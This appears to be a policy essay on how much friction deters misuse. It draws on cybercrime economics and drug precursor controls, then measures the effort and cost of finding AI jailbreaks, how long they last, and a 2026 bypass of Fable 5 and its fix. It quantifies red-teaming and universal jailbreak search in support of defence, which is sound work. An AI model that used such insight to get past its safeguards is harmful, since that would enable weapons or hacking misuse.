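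An attacker could do better if he knew whom to attack, but profitable targets are surprisingly difficult to identify. Herley considers an attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts, when only one person in 10,000 is a profitable target. He has to find visible signs that are 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that mammograms are positive about 14 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), he shows that as vulnerable people become rarer, the share of them whom an attacker can profitably reach drops dramatically.

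All of this protection depends on each attempt costing something. If an AI system can find a dog's name for one cent, the thief spends $10,000 to make $200,000. If attempts cost a thousand times less, an attacker who used to need one success in 20 attempts to break even needs only one in 20,000. He can then profit from attacking everybody, even if only one person in 10,000 is vulnerable. Herley accepts that if attacks cost nothing, users can't safely neglect any defence.

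But he doubted that costs would ever fall that far. If attacks were free, criminals would attack everyone continuously, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. He also argued that turning access into money is much harder than getting access. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices who will accept the stolen money and pass it on in a form that the bank can't recover. Each accomplice is useful only once or twice. If the dog-name thief could find accomplices for only 50 of the 1,000 accounts he opened, he would take in $10,000 and just break even, even though his searches were nearly free.

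Cheap attacks would also attract more attackers. Florêncio and Herley point out that when several attackers reach the same victim, they have to share what they take. This makes crime less profitable for each of them but doesn't help the victim.

AI therefore weakens the argument most where an attacker only needs to get in. A person who wants to read a former partner's messages, for example, doesn't need an accomplice at a bank. Florêncio and Herley deliberately leave out such cases, along with attackers who want fame or revenge and the patient, well-funded intruders known as advanced persistent threats. Their model explains why a careless internet user usually escapes ordinary criminals, but it gives no reason to think that the same costs will deter a terrorist or a hostile state.

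### The market for software exploits

Breaking into a well-defended system often requires an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The most valuable exploits use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Phone makers have spent years making their products harder to break into, and exploit prices have risen. The broker Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million for exploits in 2019. By 2024 it was offering $5 million to $7 million for ways to break into iPhones, TechCrunch reported. These are advertised prices, not records of sales, and growing demand may explain part of the rise.

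Few buyers can afford such sums. The main customers are governments and the companies that sell them spyware. Ordinary criminals have their own markets, including a Russian one that Allodi (2018) infiltrated to study why attackers adopt new methods.

High prices also encourage buyers to use an exploit sparingly, because each use might reveal the flaw and allow the maker to fix it. If a $7 million exploit lasts for 70 targets, each target costs $100,000. A government might pay that to read a rival minister's messages, but a thief would lose money breaking into almost anyone's bank account.

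Difficulty also reduces attacks that use cheaper methods. Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found that flaws requiring complex methods attracted fewer attacks, and attracted them later. Attacks spread faster and reached more targets once their signatures, the patterns that help defenders recognise them, became public. The researchers think attackers used this information to build their own tools. AI could have a similar effect by making difficult methods easier to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated break-ins typically cost $168. If attackers can find new flaws for a similar amount, exploits may not stay scarce, though defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

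The attacks continue even at today's prices. Google counted 97 flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available in 2023, and 75 in 2024. Higher prices probably limit who can carry out such attacks and make attackers choose their targets more carefully, but they do little to protect a journalist or dissident whom a government has decided to target.

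## What happened when governments restricted drug ingredients?

Computer-security researchers can say what it takes to get past an obstacle, but they have little data on how much harm it prevents. Research on illegal drugs has better data because hospitals, treatment clinics and police forces keep regular records. Governments have also restricted drug ingredients repeatedly, on known dates, so researchers can compare the harm before and after each restriction.

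A precursor is a chemical needed to make an illegal drug, and it often has legal uses too. The best-studied precursors are pseudoephedrine and the closely related ephedrine, which are ingredients in cold and allergy medicines. Most producers of methamphetamine, a highly addictive stimulant, have relied on them.

These medicines pose much the same problem for governments as capable models do for AI companies. Many buyers just have a cold. Shops in Mississippi sold more than 730,000 packages of pseudoephedrine in 2009, not counting Walmart's sales, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). But illegal use is so profitable that people bought boxes for $7 or less and resold them for $30 to $100, GAO found. Franco (2007), in *Methamphetamine*, a report for the US Congress, points out that governments can't simply eliminate the ingredients, because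 they have legitimate medical uses.

The rules also resemble restrictions on AI use. Large suppliers have to keep records of their customers and report suspicious orders. Pharmacies check photo ID and limit how much each person can buy, much as an AI company limits messages. Making pseudoephedrine takes a complex industrial process, so only a few factories produce it, just as only a few companies develop the most capable AI models.

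### Cutting off the large suppliers

Methamphetamine producers had adapted to restrictions long before anyone regulated cold medicine. In 1962 the United States restricted two pharmaceutical brands of the drug, and motorcycle gangs set up the first illegal laboratories. A crackdown on the gangs in the 1980s led underground chemists to another production method, which Franco describes as simpler and as yielding a much stronger drug. That method required ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, so Congress began to regulate them.

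Each new federal law left some products unregulated, and drug producers switched to those. According to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), the first law covered bulk powder but not tablets, and later laws covered tablets but exempted certain packaging. Similarly, when software companies fix one flaw, attackers move to another.

Even so, some of these laws had large effects. In mid-1995 the federal government tightened its rules on suppliers and shut down a company that had been diverting ingredients to illegal producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines, the family of drugs that includes methamphetamine, fell by 50%, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people arrested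 fell by 55%. But the paper found no sign of a substantial fall in property crime or violence.

The market recovered quickly. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, reports that the rise in price lasted only four months, and that purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months.

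A temporary fall can still prevent a lot of harm. If hospital admissions halved at once and then returned to normal at a steady rate over 18 months, the fall would prevent about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions.

Other rules on large suppliers had similar results. After the first federal controls took effect in 1989, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by 35%, and use there stayed lower for up to three years. After tighter controls in 1997, admissions fell by 53% but began to rise again after a year. Each time, hospitals admitted fewer users until producers adapted.

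These were unusually big shocks, and Dobkin and colleagues doubt that anyone can use them to predict the effect of ordinary restrictions. A moderate shortage might mainly affect the least addicted users, who do the least harm to themselves and others.

### Limits at the pharmacy counter

By 2004 many small producers were getting their ingredients from ordinary shops. That year Oklahoma became the first state to make pharmacies keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, ask for photo ID and log every sale. More than 30 other states had passed laws on retail sales by November 2005. In 2006 a federal law limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month.

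The number of illegal laboratories fell sharply. According to GAO, police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, a count that includes dump sites and abandoned equipment, but only about 7,000 in 2007. The laws explain only part of the decline, which began before most of them took effect. Dobkin and colleagues compared states that had already adopted limits with states that had not, and estimated that the limits reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, so production capacity within a state fell by less, about 26%, or 17% counting only the reductions that were statistically clear.

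Yet people who wanted methamphetamine could still get it. It cost about $49 a gram before the laws, and the estimated change in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, depending on the method. None of these estimates differed reliably from zero. Purity did not fall and may have risen. The share of employees testing positive for amphetamines did not change either, and the data were precise enough to rule out a change of a tenth or more. Those tests ended in April 2006, too soon to show the long-term effect of the later laws. But hospital tests continued until the end of 2007 and also showed no clear change.

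Dobkin and colleagues got the same result when they looked only at the 22 states that had acted before August 2005. This check matters because several large chains planned to restrict sales nationwide that summer, including in states without a law, which would have made the states more alike and could have hidden a real effect.

More likely, imports replaced the lost production. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that American laboratories below the largest size supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, while more than half probably came from Mexico. Freylejer and Orr (2023), cited by Giommoni and colleagues, estimated that the state laws raised US production costs by 114–190%. In the areas farthest from the Mexican border, imports grew from about 40% of supply to between 60% and 75%. This switch offset 62–83% of the price rise that would otherwise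 have followed.

The laws created a lot of friction by more than doubling costs for the people they affected, but this only displaced sales to other sellers.

### Recruited buyers and false names

The small laboratories soon returned. GAO counted more than 15,000 laboratory incidents in 2010, over twice as many as in 2007. Police officials gave two main reasons. A different production method let addicts make small amounts for themselves with less of the ingredient, and producers got around the purchase limits by recruiting other people to buy for them, including students, homeless people and the elderly.

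These recruits made the ingredient several times more expensive. A producer who could once have paid $7 for a box now paid $30 or more. Sellers of phone-verified Google accounts also charged a premium for getting past an identity check. In both markets, the check made each purchase more expensive, and middlemen earned a living by getting buyers past it.

States responded with electronic systems that linked pharmacies' records and blocked sales to customers who had reached the limit. In 2011 the main system recorded nearly 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked about 435,000 attempts. Even so, the number of laboratories kept rising. Kentucky introduced tracking in June 2008, and its laboratory incidents rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011.

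False identity documents weakened the system further. In 2012 police in Tennessee found a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The system had blocked only one of their purchases. Under the federal limit, eight people using their real names could have bought 648 grams in the same period, so the false IDs may have helped the buyers more by hiding their identities than by getting them extra pseudoephedrine. That suggests they cared about leaving a record, even though the limit barely restricted them.

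Tracking systems that block purchases can also make buyers harder to catch. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that let people exceed the limit and then alerted the police, who could use the violation to get a search warrant. After both states switched to automatic blocking, officials told GAO that suspects had become harder to identify. A blocked buyer had not exceeded the limit, so investigators had less evidence. AI companies face a similar choice between blocking a suspicious user immediately and watching the account for longer.

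### Requiring a prescription

Two states went further and required a prescription, Oregon in July 2006 and Mississippi in July 2010. This increased the friction considerably, though some patients could get a prescription by phone.

The evidence from Mississippi is stronger. In *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) compared Mississippi with a weighted average of places that together had resembled it before the law. Nearly all the weight went to Tennessee, Washington DC, Missouri and Kentucky. In the two years after the law took effect, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the weighted average. When the researchers repeated the comparison for every other state as if it had passed the law, none showed as large a drop. But they found no effect on the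 price of methamphetamine.

Police had less reason to report laboratories for much of 2011, because the DEA had run out of money to clean them up. This probably explains part of the fall in the raw figures for Mississippi and its neighbours. The lost funding is less of a problem for the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, since the other states lost it too.

Oregon's results are harder to interpret. Laboratory incidents there had already fallen by nearly 63% between 2004 and 2005, before the prescription law. After adjusting for other factors, GAO estimated that the law was associated with a further drop of more than 90%, but two studies from 2012 found no such effect. Incidents also fell by 94% in neighbouring Washington and 76% in California between 2005 and 2011, although neither state required a prescription.

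People also crossed state lines to buy the medicine. Neighbouring states recorded more than 172,000 pseudoephedrine purchases by people with Mississippi IDs. Many of these buyers may only have wanted cold medicine, but local police believed a substantial share of the purchases went to drug laboratories. Arkansas and Alabama later changed their laws to stop Mississippi residents from buying it there without a prescription.

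The prescription rule had local benefits. Methamphetamine laboratories can explode, and treating two burn patients cost more than $2 million each, according to one hospital. Mississippi recorded 81% fewer children in danger from drugs in the law's first year. In Oregon, the annual cost of cleaning up laboratories fell from about $580,000 in 2005 to $43,000 in 2011. But laboratories accounted for only a small part of methamphetamine's total cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for 2005 of $61 million for cleanup, injuries and deaths from laboratories nationwide, compared with $23 billion for all the costs of methamphetamine abuse.

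The restrictions also made it harder for honest customers to buy cold medicine. Sales in Mississippi, with or without a prescription, fell from about 749,000 packages in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the lost sales would have been to drug producers, but others would have been to people with colds who decided that getting a prescription was too much trouble. GAO could not estimate how much these people lost.

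### Mexico's shortage and recovery

Since most of the drug came from Mexico, restrictions there were more likely to affect the whole market. Mexico began reducing its imports of pseudoephedrine and ephedrine in 2005. In 2007 it announced that it would prohibit imports in 2008 and ban nearly all use by 2009. In March 2007 it also closed a pharmaceutical company suspected of illegally importing pseudoephedrine and seized more than $200 million in cash.

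Methamphetamine supply fell in both Mexico and the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States*, Mexican production declined in 2007 and early 2008, and American prices peaked in 2007. Giommoni and colleagues report that after the company closed, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and by 48% in Texas.

By late 2008 the large Mexican producers had adapted. They smuggled the restricted ingredients through other countries, bought chemicals that Mexico had not yet regulated and increasingly used other production methods. Prices fell and purity rose in 2008 and 2009. A nearly complete ban on an ingredient therefore interrupted the supply for one to two years. The ban might have been a barrier to producers with no other source or production method, but the biggest producers had both.

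The shortage also undid some of what American states had achieved. American laws had helped to shift methamphetamine production to Mexico, but when Mexican laws reduced the supply from there, users and dealers in the United States made more of their own. American production did not fall again when Mexican supply recovered, and police seized more laboratories in 2009 than in 2008.

Researchers disagree about how long the benefits lasted. James Cunningham and his colleagues found that the number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past month fell by 45% after the Mexican company closed, and had risen only partway back by 2013. This is hard to reconcile with the Department of Justice's finding that the drug was widely available again by 2009. Both findings could be true if some people quit during the shortage and did not start again afterward. But the longer a reduction lasts after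 supply recovers, the more likely it is that something besides the shortage contributed to it.

### Which restrictions worked

Giommoni and colleagues looked for every study that measured the effects of precursor controls and met basic methodological standards. They found 26, which covered 37 interventions, mostly in the United States. They judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

| What the intervention targeted | Number | Effective |
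|---|---|---|
| Large suppliers | 10 | 5 |
| Sales to individual customers | 25 | 7 |
| A company that was diverting ingredients | 2 | 2 |

Several of the effective limits on individual customers only reduced the number of laboratories, so the real difference between the rows is larger than the difference in the numbers. The most successful interventions removed an ingredient that producers needed and could not quickly replace. They doubled prices in some cases, cut purity by 40% or more, and reduced drug use by about a third. Effects lasted from a few months to at least seven years.

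Ineffective rules typically covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or left another source open. In the Czech Republic, organised groups replaced small producers and bought ingredients in neighbouring countries. After Canada tightened its rules in 2003, hospital admissions there rose by about 20%, and methamphetamine in the United States became purer. Researchers suggested that larger, more skilled producers had replaced the smaller ones, which would mean the friction had removed their weakest competitors.

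Methamphetamine producers usually recovered from restrictions within two years, but the effects on heroin and cocaine seem to have lasted longer. After a 1989 law restricted a chemical used to make heroin, the price of heroin rose by 93%, and supply remained lower for two to five years. A 2006 rule on a chemical used to make cocaine coincided with a doubling of cocaine's price and a 32% fall in the number of Americans who had used it in the past year, with little sign of recovery five to eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine and heroin producers can't move as easily and have fewer substitutes for their chemicals.

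If the cocaine result is right, requiring records and licenses for one chemical achieved more than most police campaigns, without sending anyone to prison. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins said the research behind it was either wrong or potentially the most important drug policy work of the century.

### Objections to the strongest results

James Cunningham and his colleagues produced 12 of the 26 studies in the review, including most of the evidence on cocaine and heroin, so the review's findings depend heavily on whether their method is sound. They looked for a sudden change in a monthly or quarterly series, such as hospital admissions, when a rule took effect. In most cases they also checked that the figures for drugs the rule did not cover had stayed the same.

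Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, raises several objections, the first about timing. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a coca field in Colombia to an American street, yet Cunningham's team found that US prices and purity shifted almost as soon as the rules changed. The team argues that producers kept no stockpile of the chemicals. That might explain a quick effect on production, but cocaine already on its way should have delayed the effect on American buyers.

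A change in Colombian policy is another plausible cause. Colombia appointed a new defence minister in July 2006, a few months before the American rule took effect, and shifted its focus from destroying crops to targeting laboratories and shipments. Cocaine seizures rose by 60% between 2006 and 2009, and the number of laboratories shut down rose by 26%. Comparing cocaine with heroin or marijuana can't separate the effects of the American rule from those of the Colombian campaign, because both affected only cocaine.

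Giommoni also notes that the team's studies used different starting dates for the Mexican controls. Two dated the controls from the import restrictions of November 2005. A third used January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to act, and that date coincided with a sudden change in the data. Giommoni found no evidence of manipulation, but a researcher who can choose among several dates is more likely to find one that fits.

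The early American results are more reliable. Giommoni accepts the findings on methamphetamine in the 1990s because Dobkin and Nicosia independently reached similar conclusions. But the review's total of 14 successes probably still overstates the evidence. It counts the 1995 federal rules and the closure that year of the company diverting ingredients as two effective interventions. The evidence for both is a fall of about half in Californian hospital admissions and arrests, so they may well be two measurements of the same shortage.

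Synthetic opioids such as fentanyl killed nearly 75,000 Americans in 2023, and deaths have since fallen. A paper in *Science* in January 2026 suggested that a shortage of fentanyl precursors may have contributed to the decline. This is plausible because earlier precursor shortages quickly reduced hospital admissions. But Giommoni and colleagues found no study of fentanyl that met their standards, and overdose deaths can also fall because more people carry an antidote or get treatment. A shortage would be a more convincing explanation if purity fell shortly before deaths did, and if both declines happened at about the same time in places with different health policies but the same suppliers.

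### How far the lesson applies to AI

The history of methamphetamine controls supports the claim that friction mostly stops people who would do less harm. Pharmacy limits stopped people who made small amounts at home, often for their own use, but the organisations that supplied most of the market didn't rely on pharmacies for ingredients. The same history is evidence against the stronger claim that friction no longer reduces total harm. Although methamphetamine was valuable enough to attract large criminal organisations, restrictions on their suppliers still kept many people out of hospital for months or years.

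The restrictions on drug ingredients also show that the amount of friction is a poor guide to its effect. A prescription requirement is much more trouble for buyers than a logbook, but neither had a measurable effect on price because buyers had another source. In the decision model, this means the value of the best alternative mattered more than the difficulty of the obstacle. The closure of a single large supplier affected price far more. For AI, this suggests that a reseller that supplies thousands of users may be a better target than the users themselves.

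But a drug producer needs new ingredients for every batch, so a restriction limits production for as long as it lasts. Information can be copied, so a person only has to get it once. Suppose a safeguard stops nine attempts in ten. A producer who tries to buy ingredients once a month will succeed about one month in ten, and production will fall by 90%. If attempts are independent, someone who asks an AI model for a piece of dangerous information once a month will have a 72% chance of getting it within a year, after which they can keep it and pass it on.

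The analogy works better when a person needs to keep using the model than when one answer is enough. A criminal who uses an AI agent to break into networks has to run it again for each new target. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can cut off access, and an interruption of a few months would prevent some attacks, as the shortages prevented some hospital admissions. The developer can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone who has a copy can keep running it.

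People who lose access to an AI model can also adapt faster than drug producers. Mexican producers took about a year to find new suppliers, smuggling routes and production methods. Someone banned from one AI service can sign up for another in minutes, and a working jailbreak can spread around the world in a day. Software safeguards will therefore probably stay effective for less time than the drug ingredient restrictions did.

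Finally, a partial reduction helps more with drugs than with some kinds of AI misuse. Harm from methamphetamine depends largely on how much people take, so halving the supply for a year prevents a great deal of harm. But if a terrorist group needs a model's help only once to make a biological weapon, a safeguard that delays the group by a year reduces the harm only if somebody uses that year to stop the attack or prepare for it.

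## How much effort does it take to jailbreak an AI model, and how long does a jailbreak last?

The loss of a large supplier set methamphetamine producers back by a year or two. How far a safeguard sets back someone who wants to misuse an AI model depends on how much work it takes to find a jailbreak and how long the jailbreak works before the provider blocks it. Several organisations have measured the work in hours or dollars, but there is less evidence on how long jailbreaks last.

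### Hours of expert work

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and the experts had to develop a new jailbreak. In both cases they were seeking help with biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and the two attacks worked about equally well.

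Even so, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then. The jailbroken systems' answers were also nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The effort also varies within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team (its simulated attackers), describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards while people on social media break the same model in an afternoon, since they may be asking it for different things. The effort also differs between companies, with some of their latest models taking around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours.

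The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It used data from a public hacking competition to compare models' robustness with their scores on a test of scientific knowledge. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. Davies says that more capable models tend to be slightly more robust, but that the large gains came from companies' investment in classifiers and extra training. A more valuable model therefore doesn't automatically come with more friction. Its developer has to invest in adding it, and the institute found that some developers had invested much less than others.

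In 2026 the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden hacking help on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, probably describes the same test when it reports that breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours. An earlier model had taken five hours to jailbreak for biology but only 10 minutes for other harms, so six hours for hacking suggests that OpenAI had extended its stronger defences to a second area. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

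These hours probably understate what an outsider would need. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it non-public prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some enforcement, whereas an ordinary attacker might lose several accounts in seven hours. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

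### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. It collected 67 known components of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026 it tried 1,000 random combinations on four leading models, asking for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas. The estimated cost is the average amount an attacker would spend trying random combinations until they found a universal one.

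FAR.AI also had experts put together 500 combinations that they thought would work.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost to find one at random | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Lower bound only | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Lower bound only | 0 |

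If 63 combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker needs to try about 16 to find one, so $58 comes to a little under $4 per try. For Gemini, it takes about 56 tries at $5 each. These estimates are approximate because FAR.AI also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other.

If 1,000 tries all fail, a standard statistical rule says the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, in which case an attacker would need about 330 tries on average. FAR.AI uses a limit of this sort to calculate a minimum cost for each unbroken model. It says the cost of breaking the models varies by more than a hundredfold. Starting from Grok's $58, that would put the minimum for the best-defended model above $5,800. The true cost could be much higher, and none of the combinations may work.

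The $58 cost applies to an attacker who already has a toolkit like FAR.AI's. Someone starting from scratch would have to build one or get one from someone else. But a person who knows what tends to work hardly needs to search, since more than three quarters of the experts' combinations were universal on Grok and almost half were on Gemini.

The most important limitation is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the target model does. FAR.AI calls them powerful but often more complex and expensive, and plans to include them later. It found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, although the British institute had broken that model's hacking safeguards, apparently in about six hours. OpenAI may have strengthened those safeguards before FAR.AI's test, but the simpler explanation is that skilled people who can adjust their attacks find weaknesses that a fixed list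 of attacks misses. A zero on the leaderboard means that cheap attacks made from publicly available components fail, which is enough to stop many amateurs.

### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Some defences have held up for much longer than seven hours. Early in 2025 Anthropic tested constitutional classifiers, which it trains using written rules about what is allowed. Paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week and invited the public to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

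Finding one universal jailbreak took participants 3,700 hours in total, an average of only 11 hours each. A crowd can therefore do a lot of searching even if no single member works very hard.

Anthropic put even more work into Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The model shares an underlying system with Claude Mythos 5, whose hacking skills Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as expecting people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around the safeguards. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the American government, the British institute and several private firms together spent thousands of hours on the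 safeguards before the launch, and none found one.

Anthropic's automated attackers had some success with narrower goals, getting Fable 5 to carry out forbidden hacking tasks 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 either, so a model can do well on the leaderboard and still fail often against persistent automated attacks.

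If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without a success means the average time to find one is probably at least 330 hours. That is nearly 50 times the seven hours the institute needed in 2025. But assuming a steady rate is generous, because a single new idea can suddenly make the search much easier.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that one part of the company's automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. At an assumed $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost $200,000 to $400,000. The searches could use the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which ordinary users can't see. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside firms, which could see where in the system their attempts were blocked,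 found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. For biological weapons, it says it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction".

### How long jailbreaks keep working

In 2023 a good jailbreak could last for months. For *Do Anything Now*, Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

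Providers now act faster against jailbreaks that become widely known, so FAR.AI expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well. It mostly wrote its own versions of the same ideas, and these easily jailbroke Grok and Gemini. The idea behind a jailbreak may therefore keep working long after providers block its exact wording.

A new model can stop many old jailbreaks from working at once. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of attacks that other AI systems had written to beat earlier GPT models. The table shows how often each model refused to help.

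| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are low because the attacks were designed to beat models of its generation. In normal use, classifiers would also stop some of the attacks that got past each model. Even so, upgrades can be uneven. High-risk biology attacks that almost always fail on Astra succeed about a quarter of the time on Luna, a cheaper and less capable model released less than three weeks later. Someone whose jailbreak stops working on the best model may be able to keep using it on a smaller one.

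Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an attack succeeds. If each hacking attack has an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra and the attempts are independent, 10 attacks give a 59% chance of at least one success. For 10 severe biology attacks, the chance is 17%. The classifiers would lower both figures, and one success isn't a universal jailbreak.

A newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI's experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found about as many on the newer model as on the old one, or more.

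Jailbreaks keep working indefinitely on open-weight models because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers can also remove the safeguards directly. Davies found these models about 15 times as easy to break as closed models with strong defenses.

Little is known about jailbreaks that people keep to themselves. A provider can fix only the jailbreaks it discovers or is told about, so published figures on patching tend to leave out the ones that last longest. The provider is more likely to notice a jailbreak that is widely used, as with secret software exploits.

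### The Fable 5 bypass

Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a company learning of a bypass and fixing it. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Almost immediately, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got it to discuss hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company added that persuading the model to keep talking after a refusal doesn't switch off the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious risks.

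Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of this, the American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

People disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier treated the restriction on cyberattacks as having failed within days. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested,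 including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

The safeguard failed to block something it was supposed to block, and outsiders took only a few days to show this. But if weaker models could do the same work, the bypass gave attackers no uplift. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July. The government's case is hard to assess because its letter to Anthropic gave no details of its concern.

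Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored Fable 5 on July 1. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. That limit matters because someone who tried a hundred times might well get past the classifier at least once.

The fix took at most about 18 days from the suspension, but this may not be typical. Anthropic had strong reasons to hurry, because it was under a government order and its most valuable product was offline. It also had to persuade the government, which may have taken longer than the engineering. The bypass was usable on the public model for only three days, because the suspension cut off all users.

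The new classifier that fixed the jailbreak also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic had already set its safeguards to be unusually cautious. OpenAI made a similar choice in September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI told customers to expect more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, including interruptions to work with no obvious connection to hacking. Each time a provider closes a jailbreak by blocking more requests, honest users face a little more friction.

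Anthropic has kept the same approach since. In November 2026 it released an upgraded Fable to all users but offered the less restricted Mythos only to organisations that apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What the hours mean for an amateur, a gang and a state

For someone who needs to keep using a model, the relevant cost of a jailbreak is its cost per day of access. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours costs $1,400, and one that takes 330 hours costs $66,000. The table shows the cost per day if the provider closes the jailbreak after one day, 18 days (as with Fable 5), or 240 days (as in 2023).

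| Work needed | Lasts 1 day | Lasts 18 days | Lasts 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | $1,400 | $78 | $6 |
| 330 hours | $66,000 | $3,700 | $275 |

Closing a jailbreak after one day instead of 18 raises the effort an attacker needs per day of access as much as making the jailbreak 18 times harder to find. A provider that can't make its safeguards much stronger may still be able to respond faster. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have people on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks.

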